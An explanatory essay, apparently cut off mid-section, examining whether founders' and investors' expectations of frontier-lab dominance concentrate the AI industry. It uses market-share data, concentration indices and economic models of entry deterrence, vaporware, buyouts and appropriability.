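# Do expectations of frontier lab dominance concentrate the AI industry?

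## The AI market and the claim about expectations

The AI industry consists of layers of companies that depend on one another. Chipmakers make the processors that train and run AI models, and cloud companies buy those processors in bulk and rent out time on them. Firms in the model layer use that computing power to train general-purpose models. Those that train models at or near the highest capability available are called frontier labs, and they include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes the GPT series, and Google, which makes Gemini. In the application layer, firms build products on top of models, such as coding assistants, programs that draft contracts, or agents that answer customer complaints. Some of these firms own a good deal of technology, while others sell wrappers, products that add an interface, prompts or workflow to someone else's model and have little technology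 of their own.

Many founders and investors expect the next models to be so capable that a few frontier labs will take most of the market. Their belief could change the market long before anyone knows whether they are right. A founder who thinks a lab will make her product worthless within a year may never start the company, and her investor may put the money into the lab instead. If enough people reason this way, the labs face fewer rivals and hold more capital than the quality of their models alone would have brought them. The forecast then comes true partly because people believed it, much as a rumor that a bank will fail can cause a run on it.

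### Who leads each layer

The AI supply chain is most concentrated at the bottom, among companies that few AI users deal with. In a survey of the whole chain, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run models, at about 86 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together hold 63 percent of their market. These figures are for 2025 and come mostly from market-research firms.

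Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the model layer during 2026. By late May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion, against an estimated $30–33 billion for OpenAI, according to Tech Brew's *the underdog era*. Anthropic's rate had been $4 billion the previous July. That same week, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI's, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*. Anthropic's growth then slowed, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that users disliked several of Anthropic's models but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

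The other large American contenders are Google and xAI; xAI merged into Elon Musk's SpaceX in February 2026. Chinese developers compete mainly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026.

No company leads the application layer as a whole, because it is a collection of separate markets, such as legal software, customer support and coding tools, each with its own leader. Akimitsu's survey does not cover this layer. The labs also sell applications. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own model, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's mid-year lead largely to an early focus on business customers. When a company pays for Claude, part of the money buys the model and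 part buys the product around it, and no published figure separates the two.

### The claim in three parts

The claim has three steps. People expect a capability jump, a large improvement in what models can do from one generation to the next. They act on that expectation now. The market then concentrates, meaning that a few firms come to hold most of its revenue, usage or capital. Any of these steps can fail. Founders may believe in the jump and start companies anyway, since they tend to take risks. Or they may act on the belief in a way that spreads the market out, by pursuing rewards that look larger than ever.

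Testing the chain requires turning it into predictions about data. The most direct prediction is entry deterrence, meaning that some firms stay out of a market they would otherwise have joined. If expectations deter entry, new companies should become scarcer in product areas that people expect the labs to reach soon, relative to areas they think are safe. Deterrence could happen in either layer, to a would-be rival of OpenAI or to a would-be maker of tax software.

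The claim also implies that startups crowd into wrappers. A founder who believes that training a competing model is futile, but who still wants to start a company, can rent a lab's model and build a thin product on top of it. This complicates the prediction that expectations deter entry, because a founder who launches a wrapper has entered the market. The number of startups could hold steady or even rise while the number of independent rivals to the labs falls. Detecting that fall requires looking at what new companies build and whose models they pay for, as well as how many there are.

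Entrenchment means that a few labs take the lead and keep it. A large share in one year is not enough to show this. Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2025 was perhaps a tenth of what it was in May 2026, and an industry whose leader can change that fast is hard to call entrenched. Entrenchment would be evident if the same few labs stayed in the lead through several generations of models, and challengers could not raise enough money or build good enough models to join them.

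Whether expectations of lab dominance concentrate the industry is a separate question from whether those expectations are accurate. If the labs would have won whatever anyone thought, the belief could be accurate and have no effect of its own. A mistaken belief could still do damage if it stopped people from starting good companies.

### Where the expectation comes from

Frontier labs have been among the main sources of the expectation that they will dominate. In a deck for investors in its 2023 funding round, which TechCrunch reported on that April, Anthropic wrote that companies training the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The journalist Eric Newcomer also obtained the deck and, in *Thinking Through the AI Hype* (2023), quoted its forecast that within three years Anthropic's AI could serve as a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for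 anyone in the world."

The strength of this claim depends on whom "anyone" covers. If it means only newcomers, Anthropic was predicting that no new lab would catch up with the existing ones, and Anthropic might well stay level with OpenAI. If it also includes existing rivals, Anthropic was predicting a single winner, or something close to it. The narrow reading fits better with a company that wanted to keep pace at the frontier and to raise a very large sum from investors, who like to hear that later competitors will be shut out. The forecast concerns the cycles after the 2025/26 models, so the 2027 models will be its first real test.

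At an event in India in June 2023, a venture capitalist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and added that they should not try, and that it was their job to try anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) revived the exchange in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it claimed had cost $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek's model only partly refutes Altman, because outsiders dispute the $5.6 million figure and the company grew out of a hedge fund with its own stock of chips, so it had far more resources than three engineers with $10 million. Still, DeepSeek was a newcomer, and its model embarrassed Altman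 within two years of his remark.

Altman gave his warning to the application layer in a 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC. The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reports that he described two strategies. A startup can assume that models will stay as they are and build around their current weaknesses, or assume that they will keep improving quickly and build something that gains from each improvement. Altman thought 95 percent of startups should bet on improvement and that many had not. He said that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, companies built solely around GPT-4 would get "steamrolled" merely because OpenAI had improved its model. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested asking how a startup would react to a model 100 times better, and said those that want it as soon as possible are probably on the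 right track.

People often quote "steamroll" as a threat, and it may well have scared some founders off. But a founder who took it as advice would avoid the thinnest wrappers, which patch a gap in today's model, and build a product that depends even more on a lab's next model. Fewer companies would fail when a new model came out, and the labs would keep them all as customers.

By late 2026 the expectation had stronger support than executives' remarks. In November METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about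 twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Forecasters revised their estimates at once. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published estimates in which even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied. Now, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human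 researchers than give up its AI ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

Anthropic has made the same prospect part of its business case. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also described a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which Claude would build and train its own successors, but cautioned that this was not inevitable. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must file with American regulators before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz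 read closing the loop as the core of the plan. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Companies list even unlikely risks in an S-1, so the warning deserves somewhat less weight, but it does suggest that the leading labs also fear falling permanently behind.

None of these forecasters predicted market shares. Faster research would lead to a few dominant companies only if the speed-up stayed with whoever had it first and did not leak to rivals through published methods, departing staff or the models themselves, which rivals can rent. Not everyone who follows AI investment accepts that premise. Axios wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", with Google about to raise $80 billion, and that a winner-take-all market was unlikely because most institutional investors would invest in every large AI company. Axios was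 forecasting a few winners supported by the same investors, which would still concentrate the industry, though not into a monopoly.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares. In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent,

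40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the 40 percent firm above contributes more than half of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. In 2023 the American antitrust agencies lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

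Akimitsu applied the index to the AI supply chain, layer by layer. The last column below converts each score into equal-sized firms.

| Market | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
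| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

These numbers support Akimitsu's thesis that the debate about frontier labs focuses on the wrong part of the industry, but the two model rows are weak evidence about the labs' commercial position. The release count gives Claude the same weight as a model that nobody pays for. OpenRouter's users are developers who have signed up to a service for switching between suppliers, so no lab has locked them in, and Akimitsu cautions that the platform does not cover the whole market.

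The picture is different for revenue. At the May 2026 estimates of $47 billion a year for Anthropic and $31.5 billion (the midpoint) for OpenAI, the model layer would score below 1,800 only if all the other sellers together had revenue of about $55 billion a year, scattered among small firms. It is hard to establish whether they came near that. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, charted the revenue of the frontier companies and had to leave out Google's Gemini.

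Even between just two companies, market shares depend on the measure. Anthropic has 60 percent of its combined revenue with OpenAI for May 2026. It has 53 percent of their combined value at the latest valuations, which are $965 billion for Anthropic and the $852 billion that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave for OpenAI in March. It has 35 percent of the money raised in their latest funding rounds, $65 billion against OpenAI's $122 billion. Valuations and funding rounds reflect what investors expect, while revenue reflects what customers already buy, so a belief in future dominance should appear in capital first and in revenue later, if at all.

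Revenue shares can also change too quickly to interpret reliably. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Another year at those rates from May 2026 levels would have given Anthropic about four-fifths of their combined revenue. But Anthropic grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which compounds to only about 4.4-fold in a year. An observer extrapolating in June would have predicted a monopoly, but by October the same method would have shown the two companies growing at similar rates.

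### Telling expectation apart from cost and quality

Even if concentration does rise, on whichever measure, that would not show that expectations caused it. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount before any customer pays (Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1), and an industry with such costs tends to have few firms whatever anyone believes. Better products concentrate markets too. The antitrust economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites on this point, has stressed that a concentration index can rise simply because efficient firms are winning customers, and that one has to ask why it rose. People may also expect a few labs to dominate because a few labs already do.

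Timing separates these explanations. If startups avoid a market because a lab's product is better than theirs, entry should fall after the product appears. An anticipation effect, in which startups avoid the market because they expect such a product, should begin before the product exists, when they form that expectation.

A hypothetical example shows how to measure the anticipation effect. Suppose 100 startups a quarter enter each of two product areas, and a lab announces a product for one of them that will launch in nine months. Over the next two quarters, entry falls to 80 a quarter in that area and 95 in the other. The drop of 5 in the other area is an estimate of the effect of everything else that happened in those months, such as higher interest rates or less enthusiasm for AI. The remaining 15 of the 20 lost in the announced area is the anticipation effect. The lab's product cannot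 have won any customers yet, so its quality cannot explain the gap, and neither can costs that both areas share.

Real data are messier because investors often announce deals months after agreeing to them, which blurs the dates, and labs release models so often that the wait for the next one overlaps with the impact of the last. The period after Altman's 2024 warning about GPT-5 is an unusually clean case, since the model did not arrive until August 2025 and founders had more than a year to react before they could use it.

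Even perfect dates would not show that expectations are a separate cause of concentration. If founders stay away because they correctly foresee a better product, their expectation only brings forward a result that the product would have produced anyway. Expectations are a separate cause only if the market ends up different from what costs and quality alone would have led to. The most informative cases are therefore failed forecasts, in which founders abandoned a field because they feared a lab product that then came late or turned out badly. These cases are hard to find because companies that never started leave few records.

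Expectations can also draw firms in, which seems to fit the model layer after 2023 better than deterrence does. Akimitsu's sample of frontier models from the research group Epoch AI has 30 releases for 2022, 121 for 2023, 168 for 2024 and 164 for 2025, and the concentration index by developer stayed near 500. Developers kept releasing models after Altman's "totally hopeless" remark. But these counts include only finished models, so they don't show how many teams heard the same message and never trained one.

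## How a belief about future models can keep firms out today

A forecast alone can stop a company from starting, because founders and investors make a rough estimate of a company's returns before they start or fund it.

### What a startup is worth under threat

A startup has to spend some amount F on engineers, computing power and its first sales staff before it earns anything. If the product works, it brings in a profit of π a year. An investor discounts later profits at a yearly rate r, because money next year is worth less than money now. The displacement rate, λ, is the probability the founder or investor assigns each year to a lab's new model or product wiping out the startup's profit.

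An investor who holds a startup worth V wants a return of rV a year on it. She receives the profit π, but she also expects to lose λV a year on average, since the whole value disappears if a lab displaces the company. Setting the two sides equal gives

rV = π − λV, and therefore V = π / (r + λ).

Entry is profitable only if V exceeds F. This equation assumes that a firm has no value after the event. *Entry*, a chapter of a game theory textbook (Rasmusen 2003), gives the general form, in which the firm may still have some value.

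Take a startup that costs $25 million to launch and would earn $10 million a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Displacement rate | Average time until displacement | Value of the startup | Value minus entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | $100m | +$75m |
| 15% | 6.7 years | $40m | +$15m |
| 30% | 3.3 years | $25m | 0 |
| 50% | 2 years | $16.7m | −$8.3m |

The startup has the same product, customers and costs in every row. An investor who expects a displacement rate of 15 percent funds it, and one who expects 50 percent does not, even though no lab has yet released anything that competes with it.

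The formula assumes a constant danger, but many people expect a capability jump at a particular time. A founder who felt safe until a known date and was certain of displacement then would need about 2.9 years of profit to recover the $25 million. Suppose that in late 2026 she takes the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 to mean that her market will end by December 2027. She then expects one year of profit, worth about $9.5 million, so she stays out.

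The break-even displacement rate is π/F − r, so it rises with annual profit relative to entry cost. A wrapper that costs $2 million to launch and earns $2 million a year breaks even at a displacement rate of 90 percent. At 50 percent, the $25 million company is not worth starting, but the wrapper is worth $3.3 million, well above its launch cost. Fear of displacement therefore stops expensive startups first, and they are the most likely to own technology that a lab lacks.

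### How the belief can fulfill itself

Investors try to guess the displacement rate, but their funding decisions may also affect it. A lab has a limited number of engineers and salespeople, so when investors fund many startups, it can compete with only some of them. Rivals with funding can also train or adapt models, which makes it harder for a lab to cut off a startup that depends on it.

Suppose for these reasons that the displacement rate is 20 percent when investors fund many startups and 50 percent when they fund few. If everyone expects many startups to be funded, each is worth 10/0.3, or $33.3 million, so investors fund many. If everyone expects few to be funded, each is worth $16.7 million, so investors refuse and few enter. Both outcomes are stable because nobody gains by acting alone against the general expectation. If the displacement rate falls steadily from 50 to 20 percent as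 more startups get funding, the tipping point comes when investors expect two-thirds of the possible startups to be funded. If they expect a smaller share, funding falls until few startups enter.

This holds only under three conditions. First, the two displacement rates must lie on either side of 30 percent. If they were 35 and 50 percent, nobody should enter whatever the others do, and if they were 15 and 25 percent, everybody should. Second, competition among the extra startups must not reduce profits too much. In the "many enter" case, each startup's profit can fall from $10 million to $7.5 million before entry stops being profitable. Third, no single investor can be large enough to fund a whole category at once, since that investor could move the market to the better outcome alone.

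The most doubtful assumption is that a startup is safer when others enter its market. A lab may instead see a crowd of funded startups as a sign that the market is worth entering. The displacement rate would then rise with the number of startups. A market with no startups would be safe, so someone would enter it, and the belief would correct itself.

In *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011) found that pessimism can fulfill itself without safety in numbers. They studied startups that need several rounds of money from different investors, since no single investor has enough or will commit enough. They assumed that investors together had unlimited capital, were fully rational and had identical information. Some projects still had two possible outcomes, one in which everybody invests and one in which nobody does. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare the second outcome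 to a bank run.

The belief affects entry through the price an acquirer would pay for a startup. Suppose a startup needs $20 million a round. Each round has a 20 percent chance of success, worth $100 million, a 30 percent chance of failure, and a 50 percent chance of an inconclusive result, after which the startup needs another round. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the chance of success is worth $18.2 million today, so the round loses money unless an inconclusive result is also worth something. After an inconclusive result, there is a one-in-five chance that a large company offers to buy the startup. The large company would earn $120 million from the product if it owned it, and would lose $120 million if the startup succeeded as a rival.

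Under the bargaining rule in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, the large company pays about $22 million for the startup if it expects other investors to keep funding it, because the startup would then be a dangerous rival. If the company expects the money to run out, it can let the startup die, and the price falls to about $1.7 million. The opening round is worth $0.3 million more than it costs at the higher price and $1.7 million less at the lower one. Each investor is therefore right to withdraw if it expects the others to.

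Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that the result disappears without this bargaining effect or a similar one, such as employees leaving or customers postponing purchases. The result also applies only to projects near the margin, because excellent startups get money in either outcome and poor ones in neither. An investor can protect a startup by giving it more money at the start, but then she loses the chance to stop after bad early results, which is worth most when the technology is most uncertain. In the later version of the model, *Financing Risk and Innovation*, investors who fear a shortage of future funding turn to less innovative firms. For AI, this would mean that a startup with an untested way of training models loses its backers before one that sells a predictable wrapper. The 2011 model also implies that small investors do best when everyone expects funding to continue, so a pessimistic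 market would leave more of the field to large ones.

*Financing Risk and Startup Growth* tests the prediction that fear of a future funding shortage reduces innovation, especially of novel kinds. Chen used a language model to label 40,000 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* by whether they implied limited, neutral or sufficient future funding. A smaller model, trained on those labels, then scored 18 million news articles from 1980 to 2023, and Chen linked the scores to 148,880 American startups. A similar measure of how often the press forecasts lab dominance would help show when this expectation arose, though news coverage may follow funding as well as lead it.

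In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, investors decide which outcome to expect based on a public signal, such as a key invention or news that money is heading to another sector. The signal need not carry any information about the startups. A lab's forecast of its own dominance could be such a signal. An investor who thinks Altman's warnings were salesmanship might still refuse to fund a startup because she expects the next investor to take them seriously.

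### The option to wait

A founder who is unsure how good the next model will be may do better to wait, even if entering now would be profitable. Suppose the displacement rate in her market is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, and she will learn which when the next model is released within a year. If she enters now, the startup is worth $50 million in the safe case and $12.5 million in the dangerous one. The average is $31.25 million, which is $6.25 million more than the $25 million cost of entry. If she waits, she pays that cost only in the safe case. She then has an even chance of gaining $25 million a year from now, which is worth about $11.4 million today, compared with $6.25 million from entering immediately.

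The average displacement rate in the example is 40 percent. If founders were certain of that rate, the startup would be worth only $20 million and they should not start it. Uncertainty about the rate makes the startup more valuable, because a long life adds more value than a short one takes away. Vague fear of displacement should therefore permanently deter fewer founders than a confident forecast of the same average severity, though it gives them more reason to delay.

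The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that economists who studied how fast new technology spreads had neglected what buyers expected to come next. A firm that expects a much better machine soon can reasonably refuse one that would clearly pay for itself. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modeled such buyers, tested the model, and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

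Rosenberg was writing about customers, whose hesitation can hurt a startup as much as a founder's can. If companies put off buying today's AI product because they expect a better one from a lab next year, the startup earns less now. In the example with a 15 percent displacement rate, a fall in yearly profit from $10 million to $6 million makes entry unprofitable. The startup then fails because customers expect a model that does not exist yet, even though the lab has spent nothing on competing with it.

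Faster expected progress in AI can favor either waiting or acting now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), whose author works at a venture capital firm, models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. A system installed now captures only a fraction of later improvements, because the company has built it around particular models and suppliers. If installing it teaches the company nothing extra, faster expected progress favors waiting whenever the probability that the company will want to install later is greater than that fraction. For example, if the probability is 80 percent and the system captures 30 percent of later improvements, each extra unit of expected progress adds more than twice as much to the value of waiting as to the value of acting now. If the system captures 90 percent instead, faster expected progress favors acting now.

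A pilot is better than waiting when what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs. Similarly, a founder can raise a little money to build a small version of the product and leave the larger raise until after the next model is released. That would reduce the money flowing to startups without reducing their number.

Tewari's model leaves out competition, which is the main reason founders do not wait. In the example above, waiting is better only if the market is still available a year later, so the founder should enter now if she thinks there is more than a 45 percent chance that another startup will have taken it by then. Waiting is also less attractive when labs release models so often that there is always another one to wait for, because a founder may decide that she will know little more in a year than she does today.

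### Announcements and threats

Firms have long known that customers and rivals react to product preannouncements, which are public statements, well before launch, that a product is coming. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets in which a product becomes more useful as more people use compatible ones, as telephones do. Early buyers of a new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so an established product can keep its place even when a better one is available. A preannouncement can determine whether the new product succeeds, because some customers may then wait for it instead of joining the old network. A temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, because the customers it locks in attract later ones. The effects on welfare can be positive or negative.

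AI models have a weaker form of this property. A company gains little when other companies also use Claude, apart from shared tools and experienced staff, and developers can switch models fairly easily. Farrell and Saloner's result therefore applies only partly. A lab's announcement is more likely to have an effect by influencing founders and investors than by attracting customers who want to be on the same network.

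Anyone who hears about a future product has to decide whether to believe the announcement. The marketing scholars Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao found that 47 percent of 123 key software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 came more than three months late. Some delays are honest, since software projects overrun, but firms also announce products they are unable to deliver, which the industry calls vaporware.

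Bluffing of this kind can work even on rational rivals. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, modeled an incumbent that knows whether it can launch a new product while its potential rival does not, and showed that false announcements can be part of an equilibrium. For example, suppose a lab is equally likely to be able or unable to launch a competing product. The displacement rate for a startup is 60 percent if the lab can launch and 10 percent if it cannot. With the same profit and entry cost as before, the founder should stay out only if she is more than 70 percent sure that the lab can launch. If the lab always announces when it can launch, and bluffs less than about 43 percent of the time when it cannot, its announcements will make her sure enough to stay out. If it bluffs more often, even its true announcements will no longer deter her.

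Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and commits them to nothing. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *VAPORWARE*, showed that such statements can still convey some information about a product's quality when the firm cares about its reputation. Firms can also lose money when they fail to deliver on time. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that missed launch deadlines and found that news of a delay reduced their market value by 5.25 percent on average.

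A startup has no reason to doubt that a lab is willing to improve its models, because the lab does so for its own customers whether or not anyone enters the market. A rival may doubt a threat to start a price war, because once the rival has entered, a price war hurts the firm that starts it. A startup can still doubt whether a lab is able to make the progress it forecasts, and whether it has a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's 2023 pitch, for example, went to investors, whom a lab wants to impress, and did not commit the company to a date. A forecast deserves more weight when a lab would suffer for making it falsely, as when it signs contracts for computing power that only a much better model could pay for, or lets outsiders examine its internal data. A company preparing to sell shares also risks lawsuits if it misstates facts in its filing, although a failed prediction is much harder to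 sue over.

Labs can exaggerate by accident too. An overly optimistic executive who believes what she says deters as many founders as one who lies, and a rule against deception would not apply to her. Announcing a product can also hurt a lab, because rivals learn from it that the lab thinks the market is worth having.

### Why a third lab might give up

The threat of retaliation matters more in the model layer, where entry costs billions. In an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy, one commenter argued that the frontier could settle into a stable pair of labs while everyone else gives up. A newcomer might spend $10 billion on a model that briefly leads, but the two labs would then cut prices or release a better model they had been holding back. The newcomer would be left in third place with nothing customers wanted, so investors who foresee this would never supply the money. The commenter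 compared the two labs to Intel and AMD, which had large margins and improvements in reserve to use against a serious challenger.

Each half of this argument depends on whether the leaders would really do what entrants expect. The threat to cut prices has a well-known weakness, which Rasmusen illustrates with an example. An entrant gains 40 if the incumbent shares the market and loses 10 if it fights, so it should enter unless it thinks a fight is more than 80 percent likely. But once the entrant has arrived, the incumbent earns 50 by sharing and nothing by fighting, so an entrant who knows this will expect it to share and will ignore the threat.

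Game theorists have found two ways to make an incumbent's threat to fight new entrants credible. Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit separately showed that an incumbent can build more capacity than it needs in advance. Because that capacity is already paid for when a rival arrives, the natural response is to sell at a very low price. David Kreps and Robert Wilson modeled a monopolist with branches in many towns that faces challengers in one town after another. If there is even a small chance that the monopolist is the kind that always fights, an ordinary monopolist will also fight early challengers so that later ones mistake it for that kind.

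The frontier labs partly fit both accounts. They have committed enormous sums to computing power, and serving a trained model costs relatively little, so a price war can be cheap for them. It becomes expensive, however, if customers want more computing than the labs can supply, because the labs then turn away buyers who would have paid full price. The labs also face possible rivals in many product areas, as the monopolist does in many towns, so driving a newcomer out of one area could discourage founders in the others.

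Holding a product in reserve has a precedent. In 1976 the American Romanoff Caviar Company said that it had developed synthetic caviar but would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union did so first. Rasmusen uses the story to introduce a model in which an incumbent keeps an invention unused whenever the new product, after launch costs, would earn less than the old one. This model fits a monopolist better than two leading labs. If Anthropic held back a much better model, OpenAI could take its customers by releasing one, so each lab has a strong reason to release early. Both would have to hold back together, and a participant in the same discussion doubted that investors would give billions to a lab that promised never to beat its main rival by much. Outsiders also cannot see what a lab has in reserve, so a lab could bluff about it.

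Secrecy may keep rivals out more reliably than low prices. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an incumbent developer can deter a second one in two ways. It can make its model so closed that the rival would lose money by entering even if the incumbent charged a monopoly price, or it can commit in advance to a price so low that entry does not pay. Both can work, but the low price deters entry only if the incumbent cannot raise it after the rival has stayed away, and labs can change their prices whenever they like. The analysis therefore implies that labs have a commercial reason to publish less, whatever their other reasons, although even complete secrecy fails if entry is cheap enough.

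The argument is most convincing for a company that needs private investors, sells access to its model and has no other business to support it. It doesn't apply to governments that want a national model, or to firms that give their models away and earn money elsewhere, because they may enter with no prospect of leading or of profiting from the model itself.

### Forces that draw firms in

The same capability jump that threatens a startup can also improve its product. If each new model lets the startup do more for its customers, its profit grows instead of staying at π. With growth at a rate g, the value of the startup becomes

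V = π / (r + λ − g),

as long as g is smaller than r + λ. At a displacement rate of 50 percent, profit growth of 20 percent a year brings the example back to break-even, and growth of 30 percent raises its value to $33.3 million. Faster progress probably raises both λ and g. Whether it deters a founder depends on which rises more, and two founders who share the same forecast can rationally make opposite choices because their products differ.

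OpenAI's executives advise betting on better models, which amounts to choosing a product with a high g. The Decoder reported that Brad Lightcap thought most companies could describe "a clear path for how better underlying intelligence accelerates that product". But every competing startup can rent the same improved model, so some of the gain goes to customers through lower prices, and g is smaller than the model's improvement would suggest.

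Some founders also enter because they hope to sell the company to the firm that threatens it. In the general form of the value equation, a startup that would sell for a price B when displaced is worth (π + λB) / (r + λ). At a displacement rate of 50 percent, the startup in the example breaks even if its expected price is $10 million, as it would be if one displaced startup in four sold for $40 million and the rest got nothing.

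Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that an incumbent's ability to make the market unprofitable can attract entrants who hope to be bought out. In an example from his textbook, an entrant who spends 300 on capacity would earn only 299 by competing, so it should stay out if it expects to compete. But competition also ruins the incumbent's profit. The two firms together would earn 598 as competitors, while the incumbent would earn 1,424 if it owned both. If they split the 826 gain from a buyout equally, the entrant gets 299 plus 413, or 712, for capacity that cost it 300. The incumbent cannot keep it out by building more capacity, and would do better to build less.

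The AI industry fits this case badly in one respect, because Rasmusen found that having many potential entrants, or several incumbents, can discourage entry for buyout. An incumbent gains little from buying one startup if ten others are ready to take its place, so it won't pay much. When there are several labs, a lab that pays to remove a rival also helps the other labs, which pay nothing. A founder whose wrapper resembles a hundred others should not expect a buyout, but one with technology that few others could build might get one. Labs may also buy a startup for its engineers or customers, which Rasmusen's model does not cover.

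Buyout prices and funding also depend on each other. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's reasoning, an acquirer pays well only for a startup that could survive without being bought. If investors expect the labs to win and stop funding their rivals, a lab can buy those rivals cheaply or let them fail, so they become less likely to sell at a good price as well as less likely to survive independently.

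## Whether a lab can keep the profits of a better model

Founders and investors who expect a few labs to take most of the market assume that a lab with a better model can keep the profits from it. Inventors often fail to do that. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business. By contrast, the personal computer IBM launched in 1981 contained nothing technically advanced, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

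### Teece's framework

The economist David Teece argued in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, that who profits from an invention depends on three things: how easily others can imitate it, whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to earn money from it.

Appropriability is an innovator's ability to keep the profits of an innovation, and it depends on how easily others can imitate the innovation. Appropriability is tight for Coca-Cola syrup because the company can sell the drink while keeping the formula secret. It is loose for the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimization problems that anyone can use. Patents protect profits less than people tend to assume, because rivals can often invent around them at modest cost.

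Firms compete over what a product should be until a dominant design appears. They then compete on price, and scale and experience matter more. The Model T became the dominant design in cars and the Douglas DC-3 in aircraft. A pioneer can lose at that point even if its science was right. De Havilland's Comet jet entered service several years before Boeing's 707, but its design was flawed, and the company had committed too much to it to switch.

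Complementary assets matter most when they are hard to find elsewhere. Almost any factory equipment can make running shoes, so a shoe inventor can hire a manufacturer on ordinary terms. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialized repair shops, which were of little use without the engine. Teece calls such assets cospecialized.

When an invention is hard to copy, the innovator has time to build or buy whatever else it needs. When the invention is easy to copy and the design has settled, the profits go mainly to the owners of specialized assets, regardless of who made the invention.

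Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argued that innovators find it especially hard to capture the profits from technologies that many industries can use, and he counted AI among them. The pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Teece noted that a trade secret protects a firm only if it can sell the product without revealing the technology. Unlike many earlier pioneers, a frontier lab can do this by running its model on its own servers and charging for the answers.

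### How easily rivals can copy a model

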